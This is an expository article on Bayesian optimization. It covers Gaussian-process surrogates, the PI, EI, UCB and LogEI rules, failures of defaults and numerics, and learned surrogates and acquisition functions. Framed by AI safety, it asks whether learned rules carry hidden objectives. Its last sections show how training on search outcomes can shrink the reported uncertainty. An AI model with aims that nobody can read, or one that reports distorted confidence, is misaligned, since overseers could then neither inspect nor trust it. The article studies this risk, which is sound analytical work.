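# Learned acquisition functions in Bayesian optimization, and whether they bring back hidden goals

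## Bayesian optimization and the rule that picks the next experiment

Bayesian optimization finds good settings for an experiment when each trial takes a lot of time or money and nobody has a formula that links the settings to the result. A computer program fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts what untried settings would give, and proposes the next trial. Chemists use it to tune reactions, engineers to tune robots, and machine-learning developers to choose the settings of a training run. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the usual problem as having at most about 20 adjustable variables and a limit of a few hundred trials. The limit is often tighter in materials science. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical problem there as having 5 to 15 variables,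 with each experiment taking days to weeks and costing hundreds to thousands of dollars. Google's optimization service Vizier, which runs on this method, has handled more than 70 million problems, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026).

Every Bayesian optimization program has two parts, a model that predicts the results of experiments and a rule that uses those predictions to choose the next experiment. For most of the method's history, the rule was a short formula that people derived by hand.

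### The loop in a dye laboratory

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes about the simplest version of the procedure that still involves real liquids. A robot tries to reproduce a target color by pipetting red, yellow and blue food coloring and water into a small well, always 250 microliters in total. A plate reader then measures how much light the mixture absorbs at three wavelengths. The mixture's score is the negative mean squared difference between its absorbances and the target's, so higher is better and zero is a perfect match. One run allows 48 mixtures and takes about four hours.

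The program picks the first 12 mixtures at random, simply to have some data. From the thirteenth on it repeats four steps:

1. Fit the model to all results so far. The field calls this model the surrogate, because it stands in for the experiment.
2. Score the possible next mixtures with an acquisition function, which takes the surrogate's predictions for a mixture and returns one number.
3. Make and measure the mixture with the highest number.
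4. Add the result to the data and go back to step 1.

The second step requires its own search, since there are endlessly many possible mixtures. Evaluating the acquisition function takes a fraction of a second of computing and uses no dye, so the program can climb toward the function's peak from many starting points before the robot moves.

The best result observed so far is called the incumbent. The gap between it and the true optimum is the simple regret, the usual measure for comparing optimizers. Most laboratories can't compute the simple regret because they don't know the true optimum. The dye task is an exception because Qin and colleagues made each target by measuring a real mixture. A perfect match therefore exists, up to measurement noise, and the remaining error of the best mixture found so far is the regret.

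The program matched the first target, within the plate reader's margin of error, at mixture 21 and the second at mixture 34, but it never matched the third. In that run the later wells were almost uniformly red, which Qin and colleagues interpreted as the optimizer settling into a narrow region of the possible mixtures, a standard risk in Bayesian optimization. The acquisition function sets the balance between exploitation, which means testing where the surrogate predicts a good result, and exploration, which means testing where the prediction is uncertain, since something much better may lie there. A program that only exploits can use all its experiments refining a mediocre recipe, but without any exploitation it would never refine a recipe at all.

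Qin and colleagues then ran the same three targets with a language model, Claude Opus 5, which chose the mixtures by reasoning and by writing its own analysis code. It matched all three, on its 10th, 23rd and 11th mixtures. One run per method and target is too few to rank the methods in general. The Bayesian program was also at a disadvantage because its first 12 mixtures were random, so in two of the three cases the language model finished before the Bayesian program would have made its first deliberate choice. The comparison does show that the selection policy can change while the robot, the scoring and the loop stay the same. A selection policy is any procedure, written or learned, that maps the results so far to the next experiment.

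### What the surrogate supplies

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. Of the 110 robotics and control papers with hardware experiments that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, only one used a different surrogate.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves (or surfaces, when there are several variables). Many curves are plausible before any data arrive, and each result rules out those that don't pass near it. At any untested setting, the average height of the remaining curves is the posterior mean μ, and their spread is the posterior standard deviation σ. "Posterior" means "after taking the data into account". The mean is the prediction, and the standard deviation measures how uncertain that prediction is.

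Two ingredients fix the distribution. The prior mean μ₀ is the result one expects before seeing anything. The kernel k(x, x′) states how strongly the results at settings x and x′ go together, and it normally falls with the distance between them: similar recipes should give similar colors. For noise-free results y at tested settings X, Frazier gives the posterior as

μ(x) = μ₀(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − μ₀(X))

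σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

where K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of tested settings. With a single result the matrices vanish and the idea is easier to see. Let the prior mean be 0, the prior deviation 1, and the one result 1.0. At a setting whose correlation with the tested one is ρ, the posterior mean is ρ and the posterior deviation is √(1 − ρ²). A near neighbor with ρ = 0.8 therefore gets a mean of 0.8 and a deviation of 0.6. A distant setting with ρ = 0.1 gets 0.1 and 0.995, which is hardly different from knowing nothing.

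The kernel's length scale determines how close two points must be to count as near. With the common Gaussian-shaped kernel, the correlation between two points drops to 0.8 when they are about two thirds of a length scale apart, and to 0.1 at a little over two length scales. Programs usually estimate the length scale from the data, and with a dozen results that estimate can be poor.

The prior mean influences the search more than it seems to. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) point out in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* that predictions return to the prior mean wherever data are lacking, so a high prior mean makes unvisited regions look promising and a low one makes them look unpromising. They describe a project on strontium titanate films in which the program used this effect to help the search escape local peaks. Before each choice, it set the prior mean to a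 random value between the worst and best results so far. It reached high-quality films after 44 growth runs.

Real measurements are noisy, and adding a noise term to K means the curves don't have to pass exactly through every result. Some uncertainty then remains even at tested settings, so repeating an experiment can be sensible. In the dye program, the score cannot exceed zero, but a Gaussian process fitted directly to the score would give some probability to values above zero. Qin and colleagues instead fitted three separate processes, one for each wavelength, and computed the score from their predictions.

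### Three formulas

The surrogate gives two numbers for every candidate, and an acquisition function has to make one out of them. Write y* for the incumbent and let z = (μ − y*)/σ, the number of deviations by which the prediction lies above the incumbent. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. For a maximization problem the three classic rules are then:

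Probability of improvement: PI = Φ(z)

Expected improvement: EI = (μ − y*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z)

Upper confidence bound: UCB = μ + κσ

PI is the probability that a candidate beats the incumbent by any amount. It dates to Harold Kushner's 1964 work on finding the peak of an unknown curve from noisy measurements. Its weakness is that it ignores the size of the gain, so a near-certain gain of one thousandth outranks a fair chance of doubling the result. Users can add a margin ξ so that only gains larger than ξ count.

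Jonas Močkus proposed EI in 1974. Frazier derives it by supposing that only one experiment remains, after which you must hand over the best setting you have tested. If the new result f beats the incumbent, you gain f − y*; otherwise you gain nothing. Averaging that gain over the surrogate's bell curve for f gives the formula above. The rule spread only after 1998, when Donald Jones, Matthias Schonlau and William Welch paired it with a Gaussian process in an algorithm they named Efficient Global Optimization. EI is still the common starting point. The dye program maximized a logarithmic version of it. EDBO, an open-source package that the Doyle group released in 2021 for tuning chemical reactions, uses a version that proposes several experiments at once, according to *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025).

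The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule scores each candidate optimistically, as if its result would land κ standard deviations above the prediction. The user chooses κ, and a larger value means more exploration. Srinivas and colleagues worked out the Gaussian-process form in 2010. In an example from Wakabayashi and Otsuka, a UCB program adjusted four variables in carbon-nanotube growth (two gas pressures, water vapor and temperature) and found conditions for fast growth within about 100 experiments.

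The three rules can pick different candidates from the same predictions. Suppose the incumbent is 1.0. Candidate A has a predicted mean slightly above that and a small deviation, and candidate B has the mean and deviation calculated earlier for the near neighbor.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean μ | 1.1 | 0.8 | |
| Posterior deviation σ | 0.1 | 0.6 | |
| PI | 0.84 | 0.37 | A |
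| EI | 0.108 | 0.153 | B |
| UCB with κ = 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | B |

PI favors A because A's predicted mean is one standard deviation above the incumbent, while B's is a third of a standard deviation below. PI ignores the size of the possible gain. EI takes it into account and favors B. B's first term subtracts 0.074 because its mean is below the incumbent, but its second term adds 0.226 because its spread is wide. A's two terms add only 0.084 and 0.024. B will probably fail to beat the incumbent, but when it succeeds, its average gain is about 0.41, compared with 0.13 for A, which more than makes up for the failures. UCB also favors B, though its method is cruder. Each standard deviation it adds to the mean raises B's score by 0.6 and A's by only 0.1.

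We can also calculate what would change each rule's choice. UCB switches to A if κ drops below 0.6, and PI switches to B if the user requires a margin above 0.16. A chemist who wonders why the program picked B, which looks unpromising, can find the reason in one line of arithmetic and can challenge the mean, the standard deviation or the rule.

Other hand-written rules need more computation. Thompson sampling draws one curve at random from the surrogate's distribution and tests the setting where that curve peaks. If A and B were the only options and their results were independent, it would pick B about 31 percent of the time. The knowledge gradient scores a candidate by how much testing it should raise the highest posterior mean across all settings, including untested ones. Entropy search picks the experiment that should most reduce uncertainty about where the optimum lies.

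Nearly all of these rules are myopic, meaning that they choose as if the next experiment were the last. Frazier notes that EI, the knowledge gradient and entropy search are each optimal, by their own measure of success, when one experiment remains, but that this is not guaranteed when more remain. An early experiment might be worth running only because its result would help choose the next ten. In principle a program could plan the whole sequence by working backwards from the end, but the number of possible futures grows too fast for exact planning to be feasible in practical problems. In 2018 Frazier judged that the errors and extra computation of approximate planning often cancelled out the benefit. Stenger and colleagues are more hopeful about approximate planning in 2026, though they still find mostly myopic rules in robotics and control.

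### Replacing the formula

No formula is best for every problem. Stenger and colleagues cite a benchmark on ten simulated controllers in which EI and a variant of entropy search did about equally well on average and UCB slightly worse, but they don't generalize from it. Aglietti, Ktena and colleagues (2024), in *FunBO*, call the choice of rule ad hoc because performance varies so much from one kind of problem to another. An obvious alternative is to have a computer learn the rule from many past or simulated problems, which might also give the rule some foresight. The formula is easy to replace within the loop. Volpp, Fröhlich and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning Acquisition Functions for Transfer Learning in Bayesian Optimization*, replaced it with a neural network and left everything else unchanged. In *IQS-BO* (2026), a trained network estimates which candidate on a list is most likely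 to be the best.

The swap also matters for AI safety. Some safety researchers want powerful systems that predict without pursuing goals, and they need those systems to be useful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called a "Scientist AI", and argues that its probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments without agents trained by reinforcement learning. Bayesian optimization with a hand-written rule shows how this could work. The surrogate only predicts, and any aim the system has is in the formula, which anyone can read and change.

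A learned rule is harder to classify. Training selected its parameters for a high score on some objective, but the parameters don't show what that objective was, and a rule that scored well in training may be tracking something slightly different. It is unclear whether a system that uses such a rule instead of the formula is still a predictor with a scoring rule attached or once again an optimizer with aims that nobody can read from its parameters.

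## How transparent hand-written acquisition rules are in practice

People who call expected improvement (EI) transparent may mean any of three things. They may mean that the formula is readable, so anyone who knows some statistics can tell what raises a candidate's score. They may mean that a single decision is traceable, so after the program proposes an experiment, someone can recompute the scores and see why it chose that candidate. Or they may mean that the whole system is predictable, so someone who knows the method can forecast where it will search and when it will get stuck.

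Expected improvement (EI) is easy to interpret because its score rises with the prediction and with the uncertainty. However, the tutorial *Thinking inside the box* (2022) points out that the exact formula needs a Gaussian process and noise-free measurements. With noisy measurements, the incumbent (the best result so far) may just have been a lucky reading.

Tracing a decision is harder. The one-line calculation that explained the earlier choice between candidates A and B started from each candidate's mean and standard deviation. Both values come from the surrogate and depend on its kernel settings.

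### One length scale, two different experiments

Suppose a chemist has run a reaction once, at 60 °C, and got a result of 1.0 on a scale where the prior mean is 0 and the prior deviation is 1. The next run can be at 70 °C or 90 °C. With the Gaussian-shaped kernel, two temperatures d degrees apart have correlation ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. The earlier formulas for a single result give the mean and deviation, which we can use to calculate EI for two values of ℓ.

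| Length scale | Mean, deviation at 70 °C | EI at 70 °C | Mean, deviation at 90 °C | EI at 90 °C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 0.61, 0.80 | 0.159 | 0.01, 1.00 | 0.085 | 70 °C |
| 30 °C | 0.95, 0.32 | 0.104 | 0.61, 0.80 | 0.159 | 90 °C |

Both rows use the same data, incumbent and formula. With the short length scale, 90 °C is so far from the tested point that the surrogate's prediction there is close to its low prior mean. With the long one, 70 °C should give nearly the same result as 60 °C, which leaves little to gain. The choice flips at a length scale just above 20 °C. The length scale acts as a step size. If the program could pick any temperature, EI would peak 0.89 length scales from the tested point, which is about 9 degrees away with the short length scale and 27 with the long one.

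We can't tell from the chemist's data which row is right, because a single result is equally probable under every length scale. The length scale therefore has to come from a prior or a software default. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) reports that fitting a length scale to one data point using a prior gave the prior's most probable value.

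More data usually help, but the fitting can fail silently. In a test with 1,000 variables and ten data points, Papenmeier and colleagues fitted the length scale by maximum likelihood, which looks for the value that makes the observed results most probable. It stayed at its starting value of about 0.69, the default in the GPyTorch library. The fitting routine uses the slope of the likelihood to adjust the length scale. When all the points are so far apart that the surrogate treats them as unrelated, a small change in the length scale doesn't affect the likelihood, so the slope is numerically zero and the routine makes no adjustment. A log of that run would list 0.69 as the fitted length scale, although no data had influenced it.

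*A hierarchical expected improvement method for Bayesian optimization* (2019) attributes excessive exploitation by expected improvement to the standard practice of estimating the surrogate's overall variance from the data and plugging the estimate into the formula.

### Defaults and the 20-variable limit

The rule of thumb that Bayesian optimization works for up to about 20 variables depends partly on the surrogate's default length scale. Two random points in a cube with sides of length 1 have an average squared distance of D/6, where D is the number of variables. With a length scale of 0.5, points at that distance have a correlation of 0.14 when there are 6 variables and 0.0003 when there are 24. In the second case, a measurement at one point gives the surrogate almost no information about the other. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) calculated in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs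 Great in High Dimensions* that with 24 variables, such a surrogate treats even 5,000 evenly spread points as independent.

They addressed this by making the prior on the length scale grow with the square root of the number of variables. The most probable length scale is then 0.5 for 6 variables and 1.0 for 24, which brings the typical correlation back to 0.14. They also held the surrogate's overall variance constant, but otherwise used an ordinary Gaussian process and an acquisition function from the EI family. Compared with methods designed specifically for high-dimensional problems, the resulting method ranked first or second on nearly all of five realistic tasks with 124 to 6,392 variables.

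BoTorch, a widely used open-source library, switched its default to this prior in version 0.12.0 and credits it to Hvarfner and colleagues in its source code. In *BO-Arena*, a benchmark of high-dimensional methods, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) found the earlier default far weaker than the new one, though their comparison also changed how the program computes EI. The description "EI with a Gaussian process in BoTorch" could therefore refer to either of two very different optimizers, depending on the version used.

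Experts who could read the formula for expected improvement (EI) still mispredicted its behavior. Many papers claimed that in high dimensions EI wastes experiments on the edges of the search space, where uncertainty is greatest. Hvarfner and colleagues proved nearly the opposite for a surrogate that has learned little. If the results are almost uncorrelated and the incumbent, the best result so far, lies above the prior mean, EI's next choice must correlate substantially with the incumbent. In the reaction example, their bound requires a correlation of at least 0.54, and EI actually peaks at 0.67. With a short length scale, only close neighbors correlate that strongly, so the program keeps choosing points near its best result. Hvarfner and colleagues observed this with as few as six variables.

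EI does favor the edges of the search space under other surrogates. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) proved in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that EI always picks a point on the boundary if the surrogate can only represent straight-line relationships. When they mapped the inputs onto a sphere, which has no boundary, this very crude model matched the best methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 variables. *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm*, however, describes EI as widely known to be too greedy. Researchers have therefore criticized EI both for exploring too much and for exploring too little, and either criticism can be true depending on the surrogate.

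### When the program can't find the highest score

Even with a good length scale, the program has to find the setting with the highest score. It usually does this by hill climbing, which follows the slope of the score upward from several starting points. *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization* (Ament, Daulton and colleagues, 2023) showed that EI often has no slope that a computer can detect.

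We can write EI as σh(z), where h(z) = φ(z) + zΦ(z) and z is again the number of deviations by which the prediction lies above the incumbent. As a search progresses, the incumbent rises and the deviations shrink, so z becomes strongly negative at most settings. The function h then falls about as fast as the tail of a bell curve. At z = −10 it is roughly 7 × 10⁻²⁵, and at z = −40 roughly 10⁻³⁵¹. Standard double-precision arithmetic has no positive number below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the computer stores zero. The slope becomes zero as well, and a hill climber that starts there doesn't move. If every starting point lies in such a region, the program simply proposes one of its random starting points, which amounts to random search, and it gives no error message.

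Ament and colleagues measured how common this is on the Ackley function, a standard test problem with many small bumps and one narrow peak. The share of settings with a slope below 10⁻¹⁰ grew with the number of variables and the number of results, until these settings made up most of the space. The cause was the rarity of good results, not a poor surrogate. In one typical run with 60 data points, the surrogate predicted well and its uncertainty was reasonable, but most settings still lay many standard deviations below the incumbent. Even on a smooth ten-variable bowl with a single lowest point, about the easiest problem there is, the program with EI stalled after about 75 experiments.

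The repair is to maximize the logarithm of EI. A logarithm preserves order, so the same candidate has the highest score. But taking the logarithm of a stored zero gives minus infinity, so the program must compute log h directly, without computing h first. For very negative z, Ament and colleagues use

log h(z) ≈ −z²/2 − ½ log(2π) − 2 log|z|

and for moderately negative z a longer expression that is exact. At z = −40 the formula gives −808.3, an ordinary number, and the slope there is about 40, which is plenty to climb. With this version, called LogEI, the program kept improving on the bowl. On the Ackley function its lead over plain EI grew with the number of variables. Scientists have adopted it for practical work: *Towards best practices in low-dimensional semi-supervised latent Bayesian optimization* (2025), on the design of antimicrobial peptides, uses LogEI because it is easier to maximize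 numerically.

EI and LogEI are in theory the same selection policy, so for years researchers who benchmarked "EI" were partly measuring how badly their software maximized it. Ament and colleagues add that if plain EI ever beat LogEI on a problem, the advantage would be due to the random candidates. They also found cases, such as planning a path for a rover, where LogEI made no significant difference. Maximizing the score more effectively doesn't help much if the surrogate's predictions are poor.

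LogEI doesn't fix every flat region, either. In Papenmeier and colleagues' tests with many variables and short length scales, a hill climber on LogEI still didn't move. The cause there is different. Far from all the data, every setting has the same prior mean and standard deviation, so the score really is flat, and taking its logarithm doesn't change that.

Where the acquisition function's slope vanishes, the starting points determine which experiment is chosen, and software packages select those points differently. According to Ament and colleagues, scikit-optimize starts from uniformly random points, Spearmint from small perturbations of the incumbent, and BoTorch from random points that it samples more often where the score is high. Papenmeier and colleagues showed how much this can matter on problems with 100 variables. With short length scales, a program searched locally if its starting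 points included some near the best results, and at random if they did not. Two laboratories could therefore use the same data, surrogate and formula and still run quite different experiments.

### Rules that have no exact formula

EI has a formula that a program can evaluate exactly. Entropy search is easy to describe, but nobody has an exact formula for the expected drop in uncertainty about the optimum under a Gaussian process. *α-PFN* (2026) reviews the approximations used instead. Predictive entropy search draws approximate curves from the surrogate, finds the peak of each, and estimates how uncertain the next result would still be if the optimum were there. It can't impose that condition exactly, so it imposes simpler ones, such as requiring the peak to be at least as high as every result so far. Max-value entropy search uses only the height of the peak. It treats the prediction as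 a bell curve cut off at that height, which is accurate only without measurement noise.

The knowledge gradient has a similar problem. Computing it exactly would require updating the surrogate and searching for its new highest mean for each possible result of an experiment, so in practice the program averages over a limited number of simulated results. The version of EI that proposes several experiments at once also relies on simulation. The code for these rules therefore computes something slightly different from their short, readable definitions, and a candidate's score can depend on the random draws. The neural network that *α-PFN* trains to output entropy-search scores likewise replaces another approximation.

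### Faults that people can locate

However, researchers were able to find and reproduce these faults, and in several cases fix them, because each part of the program has a stated purpose. The search step is supposed to return the setting with the highest EI, so Ament and colleagues could compare the EI values it reached with higher ones that were available. Hvarfner and colleagues could change the length-scale prior without changing the acquisition function.

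In *BO-Arena*, Doumont and colleagues traced one discrepancy to individual lines of code. The public code for GIT-BO, a recent high-dimensional method, includes a version of Hvarfner and colleagues' optimizer for comparison, and that version performed noticeably worse than the original. It used plain EI instead of LogEI. It sampled the score at 3 points and started a local search from the best one, while the original sampled 1,024 and started from four. It also appeared to rescale the results before fitting the surrogate but leave the incumbent in the original units. For example, yields between 40 and 90 percent, divided by their range of 50, become 0.8 to 1.8. If the incumbent stays at 90, every candidate's predicted yield is far below it, and EI is practically zero everywhere. GIT-BO's first author told Doumont and colleagues that the code behind the published results had neither the scaling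 error nor plain EI. The two groups had not yet established which code had produced those results.

The reply has limits, though. EI became popular after 1998, but nobody fully diagnosed its vanishing gradients until 2023, even though an early version of the SMAC package already contained a partial fix. Researchers can also disagree about why a system works even when they have all its source code. Papenmeier and colleagues attribute good results on problems with around 1,000 variables to local search near the best points. Doumont and colleagues switched off the local sampling in Hvarfner and colleagues' optimizer and saw no loss in performance on the problems they tried. They suspect that hill climbing on LogEI makes the choice of starting points unimportant.

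None of these faults gave a program a new goal. When a part failed, the program tested random settings or stayed too close to the best setting it had found, and someone could detect the failure by comparing that part with its specification.

This suggests a fair baseline for comparing hand-written rules with learned ones. A hand-written rule is transparent in that people can check each part against a written account of what it should compute. They can trace its decisions only if the log also includes the fitted kernel settings, software version, starting points and random seed. Any tool that explains those decisions to users needs the same record. The baseline shouldn't include predictable behavior, because even specialists have had to run experiments to learn how expected improvement (EI) behaves.

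A neural acquisition function can meet the logging requirement as well as a hand-written rule, since anyone can rerun a stored network on stored inputs. It can also avoid the trouble of searching a continuous space for the highest score, as *IQS-BO* does by scoring a finite list of candidates. Checking the scores is harder. If a network trained only for good final results gives a candidate a strange score, there may be no separate calculation that shows whether the score is a mistake or a useful discovery. A network trained to reproduce a known quantity, as in *α-PFN*, is easier to check because slower methods can estimate the same quantity.

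## Learning the predictor or learning the choice

People can check more or less of a learned optimizer depending on which part of the loop the network replaces and what its training rewarded. The smallest change is to learn the surrogate and apply a hand-written rule, such as expected improvement (EI), to its predictions. A network can also learn to output the value of a known rule that is slow to compute, as *α-PFN* does for entropy search. In Volpp and colleagues' MetaBO, a network replaces only the scoring formula. Finally, a single network can map the results so far directly to the next experiment.

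| Learned part | Usual training signal | What a person can still inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, with a fixed rule on top | How probable the model makes real or simulated results | The predictions, which later results can confirm or contradict, and the rule's arithmetic |
| Value of a fixed rule | Scores computed on simulated functions | Whether the network's scores match a slower calculation |
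| Scoring rule, on top of a fixed surrogate | Outcomes of whole runs, or the best candidate on simulated functions | The surrogate's predictions, but no formula that turns them into a score |
| Whole map from data to next experiment | Outcomes of runs, records of other optimizers, or the best candidate on simulated functions | The data that go in and the choice that comes out |

### Surrogates trained on simulated functions

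A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that outputs Bayesian predictions for a new dataset in one pass. Müller, Feurer and colleagues (2023), in *PFNs4BO*, used PFNs in place of the Gaussian process. Training repeats four steps, millions of times:

1. Draw a random function from a simulator. In one version, the simulator draws length scales, an output scale and a noise level, and then a function from the Gaussian process with those settings.
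2. Compute noisy results at random points and hide one of them.
3. Feed the network the other results and the location of the hidden one. The network outputs a probability distribution for the hidden result.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the true value.

This penalty is lowest, on average, when the forecast probability matches the actual frequency. Suppose that the next result beats the incumbent in 30 percent of the simulated datasets that resemble the chemist's results so far. The average penalty is then 0.61 for a forecast of 30 percent, 0.69 for 50 percent and 0.76 for 10 percent. If the simulator is the prior, 30 percent is also the Bayesian posterior probability, so a network that minimizes the penalty approximates Bayesian prediction. Müller and colleagues checked this against a simple Gaussian process whose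 exact posterior they could calculate. The network's predictions matched that posterior poorly after 100,000 simulated datasets and closely after 20 million.

Once trained, the network's parameters stay fixed, and each new result is added to its input. This removes the need to settle on one length scale, which caused trouble in the reaction example. A PFN trained on functions with many length scales in effect averages over them, giving more weight to those that agree with the data. It therefore has no single length scale that a person can inspect, but a person can read the simulator instead, and can add assumptions to it that are awkward to express in a kernel. Müller and colleagues made 30 percent of the variables irrelevant in one version, and in another let users say roughly where they expected the optimum.

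The PFN divides the range of possible results into bins and predicts a probability for each, so its prediction needn't be a bell curve. To compute EI, we multiply each bin's probability by its average gain over the incumbent, then add up these products for the bins above the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent is 1.0, and the PFN gives probability 0.2 to results between 1.0 and 1.5, 0.1 to results between 1.5 and 2.0, and zero to higher ones. The average gains in those two bins are 0.25 and 0.75, so EI is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.125.

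On 1,000 simulated ten-variable problems, the PFN and a conventionally fitted Gaussian process tied 660 times, the PFN won 171 times, and the Gaussian process won 169 times. On real tuning problems, the best PFN beat HEBO, a competition-winning Gaussian-process optimizer, on two benchmarks and was level or slightly behind on a third when both used standard starting points. Müller and colleagues warn that PFNs do worse on data that the simulator would rarely produce, a problem that affects Gaussian processes less.

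### Surrogates trained on earlier experiments

A laboratory with records of similar problems can learn the prior from them. *Pre-trained Gaussian processes for Bayesian optimization* (Wang, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) introduced HyperBO, which keeps the Gaussian process and learns its prior mean, kernel and noise level. If earlier projects all tested the same settings, the average result at each setting estimates the prior mean there, and the covariance between two settings' results across projects estimates the kernel for that pair. HyperBO fits the Gaussian process to those estimates. If the projects tested different settings, it searches for the mean and kernel that make the recorded results most probable.

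Wang and colleagues describe the result as a stand-in for a practitioner's belief, which people find hard to write down as a kernel. When tuning the training of deep networks, HyperBO needed on average at most a third as many trials as the best alternative, though collecting the earlier results had taken about 12,000 machine-days. HyperBO's guarantees assume that the old and new problems are independent draws from one Gaussian process. The method keeps the mean and kernel fixed during a run. According to *Pre-training helps Bayesian optimization too* (2022), this avoids training a search strategy on data that the strategy itself selects.

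HyperBO needs earlier problems with the same variables. *Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization on Heterogeneous Search Spaces* (Fan, Han and Wang, 2023) removes that requirement by training a network to output a prior for each length scale from a short description of the corresponding variable, such as whether it is discrete or continuous.

*Few-Shot Bayesian Optimization with Deep Kernel Surrogates* (Wistuba and Grabocka, 2021) introduces FSBO, which puts a neural network inside the kernel. The network turns each recipe into a list of numbers, and the kernel compares those lists, so two very different recipes can count as neighbors if similar pairs behaved alike in past tasks. Training makes the results of past tasks as probable as possible under the model. On a new task, the program briefly adjusts the kernel to the new data and chooses experiments with EI. In a demonstration, FSBO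 trained on sine waves of random height and phase, then found a peak of a new wave within three steps. People can't interpret the lists directly, but they can compute the kernel's correlation between any two recipes and ask a chemist whether it is plausible.

Some users now skip this training and use TabPFN, a PFN trained on many kinds of simulated tables for general prediction rather than optimization. *Out-of-the-Box Tabular Foundation Models for Bayesian Optimization in Materials Discovery* (2026), from TabPFN's developer Prior Labs, replayed 15 finished campaigns in materials science and chemistry, revealing the recorded result of each experiment a program picked. It compared 11 surrogates under five hand-written rules. A TabPFN combination came first on both collections of campaigns, but the best rule differed between them, so the choice of rule still mattered with a stronger surrogate.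 A replay can only reorder experiments that somebody has already run.

In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an older version of TabPFN was about as accurate as Gaussian processes. In 87 comparisons on test functions, the Gaussian process had significantly lower error in 40 and TabPFN in 37. TabPFN was better at ranking untested points, doing so more accurately in 52 comparisons, against 33 for the Gaussian process. Wistuba and Grabocka argue that ranking is what matters when the aim is to find the best setting. But EI also uses the size of the predicted gain and the uncertainty, so accurate ranking isn't enough for it.

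### Learning the value of a known rule

In a simulated function the optimum is known, at least approximately, and *α-PFN* uses this to learn entropy-search scores in two stages. A base PFN predicts results with and without a hint about the optimum. The hint usually reduces the prediction's uncertainty, and the size of the reduction measures how much information the result gives about the optimum. A second PFN then learns to predict this reduction from the data alone, and the average of its prediction is the entropy-search score. The network was between 1.6 and 72 times faster than the usual approximations and often matched their results, though less reliably on functions unlike the simulated ones. Müller and colleagues similarly trained a PFN for the knowledge gradient, and it beat EI on four search spaces with few variables. In both cases, people defined the score before training began.

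### A kernel trained on the success of the search

Iwata (2021), in *End-to-End Learning of Deep Kernel Acquisition Functions for Bayesian Optimization*, uses almost the same parts as FSBO: a neural network inside the kernel, a Gaussian process and a fixed formula such as EI or the upper confidence bound (UCB). Going by its place in the loop, Iwata's network is part of a learned surrogate. After some ordinary training on past results, however, the program switches to reinforcement learning:

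1. Pick a past task at random, with one starting result.
2. Run ten steps of Bayesian optimization, choosing candidates at random but favoring those with high acquisition values.
3. After each step, record the gap between the task's true best result and the incumbent.
4. Change the kernel so that choices followed by small gaps become more likely.

The formula stays fixed, but the correction passes back through it and the Gaussian process to the kernel, so how well the choices work shapes the predictions.

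Iwata tested the method on a simulated reader who looks for a preferred document among 500 and must read a document to judge it. The method had the smallest average gap in every comparison, including those with an identical network trained only to assign high probability to past results. Its lead over that network was in the early choices and had almost disappeared by the tenth. Training took five to seven times as long. Iwata does not report how accurate the predictions were.

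### Whether the predictions are still beliefs

Someone who reads a model's predictions as beliefs expects, for example, about 90 percent of results to fall inside its 90 percent intervals. Statisticians call predictions that meet this expectation calibrated. *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2021) proves guarantees for calibrated models in decisions that minimize an expected loss, and notes that common acquisition functions fit this description. FSBO's training penalizes intervals that are too wide or too narrow, but Iwata's second stage does not, because its reward depends only on which candidates the program chooses.

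The earlier candidates A and B have means of 1.1 and 0.8 and deviations of 0.1 and 0.6, so UCB with κ = 1 picks B, which scores 1.4 to A's 1.2. Suppose runs on the training tasks go better when the program picks safer candidates like A. The user has fixed κ, so training can't lower it, but it can halve every deviation. A then scores 1.15 and B 1.10, the same as with κ = 0.5 and the original deviations. In Iwata's kernel, dividing the signal and noise variances by four has this effect and leaves every predicted mean unchanged. A chemist who saw a deviation of 0.3 for B would take the prediction to be fairly certain, when in fact training had shrunk the deviation because less exploration gave better runs.

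The predictions remain coherent, because the Gaussian process applies Bayes' rule correctly to any valid kernel. They match what someone who started from that kernel would believe. But the only reason to start from it is that searches using it went well.

*Automatically Learning Compact Quality-aware Surrogates for Optimization Problems* (2020) gives a good argument for training this way: a model trained with a generic prediction loss may lead to poor decisions. A model of limited size has to be wrong somewhere, and training on decisions can push the errors to places where they do little harm, such as recipes nobody would try. This argument is incomplete here, though, because EI and UCB are myopic, while Iwata's reward covers ten choices. Even if the model could predict perfectly, false predictions might score better by making up for the formula's lack of foresight.

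We don't know whether this happened in Iwata's experiments, since the first stage of training may have kept the predictions close to calibrated. *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) measures calibration separately for surrogates trained on random data and on data that the optimizer selected. It would be easy to run both checks on Iwata's kernel and its conventionally trained counterpart.

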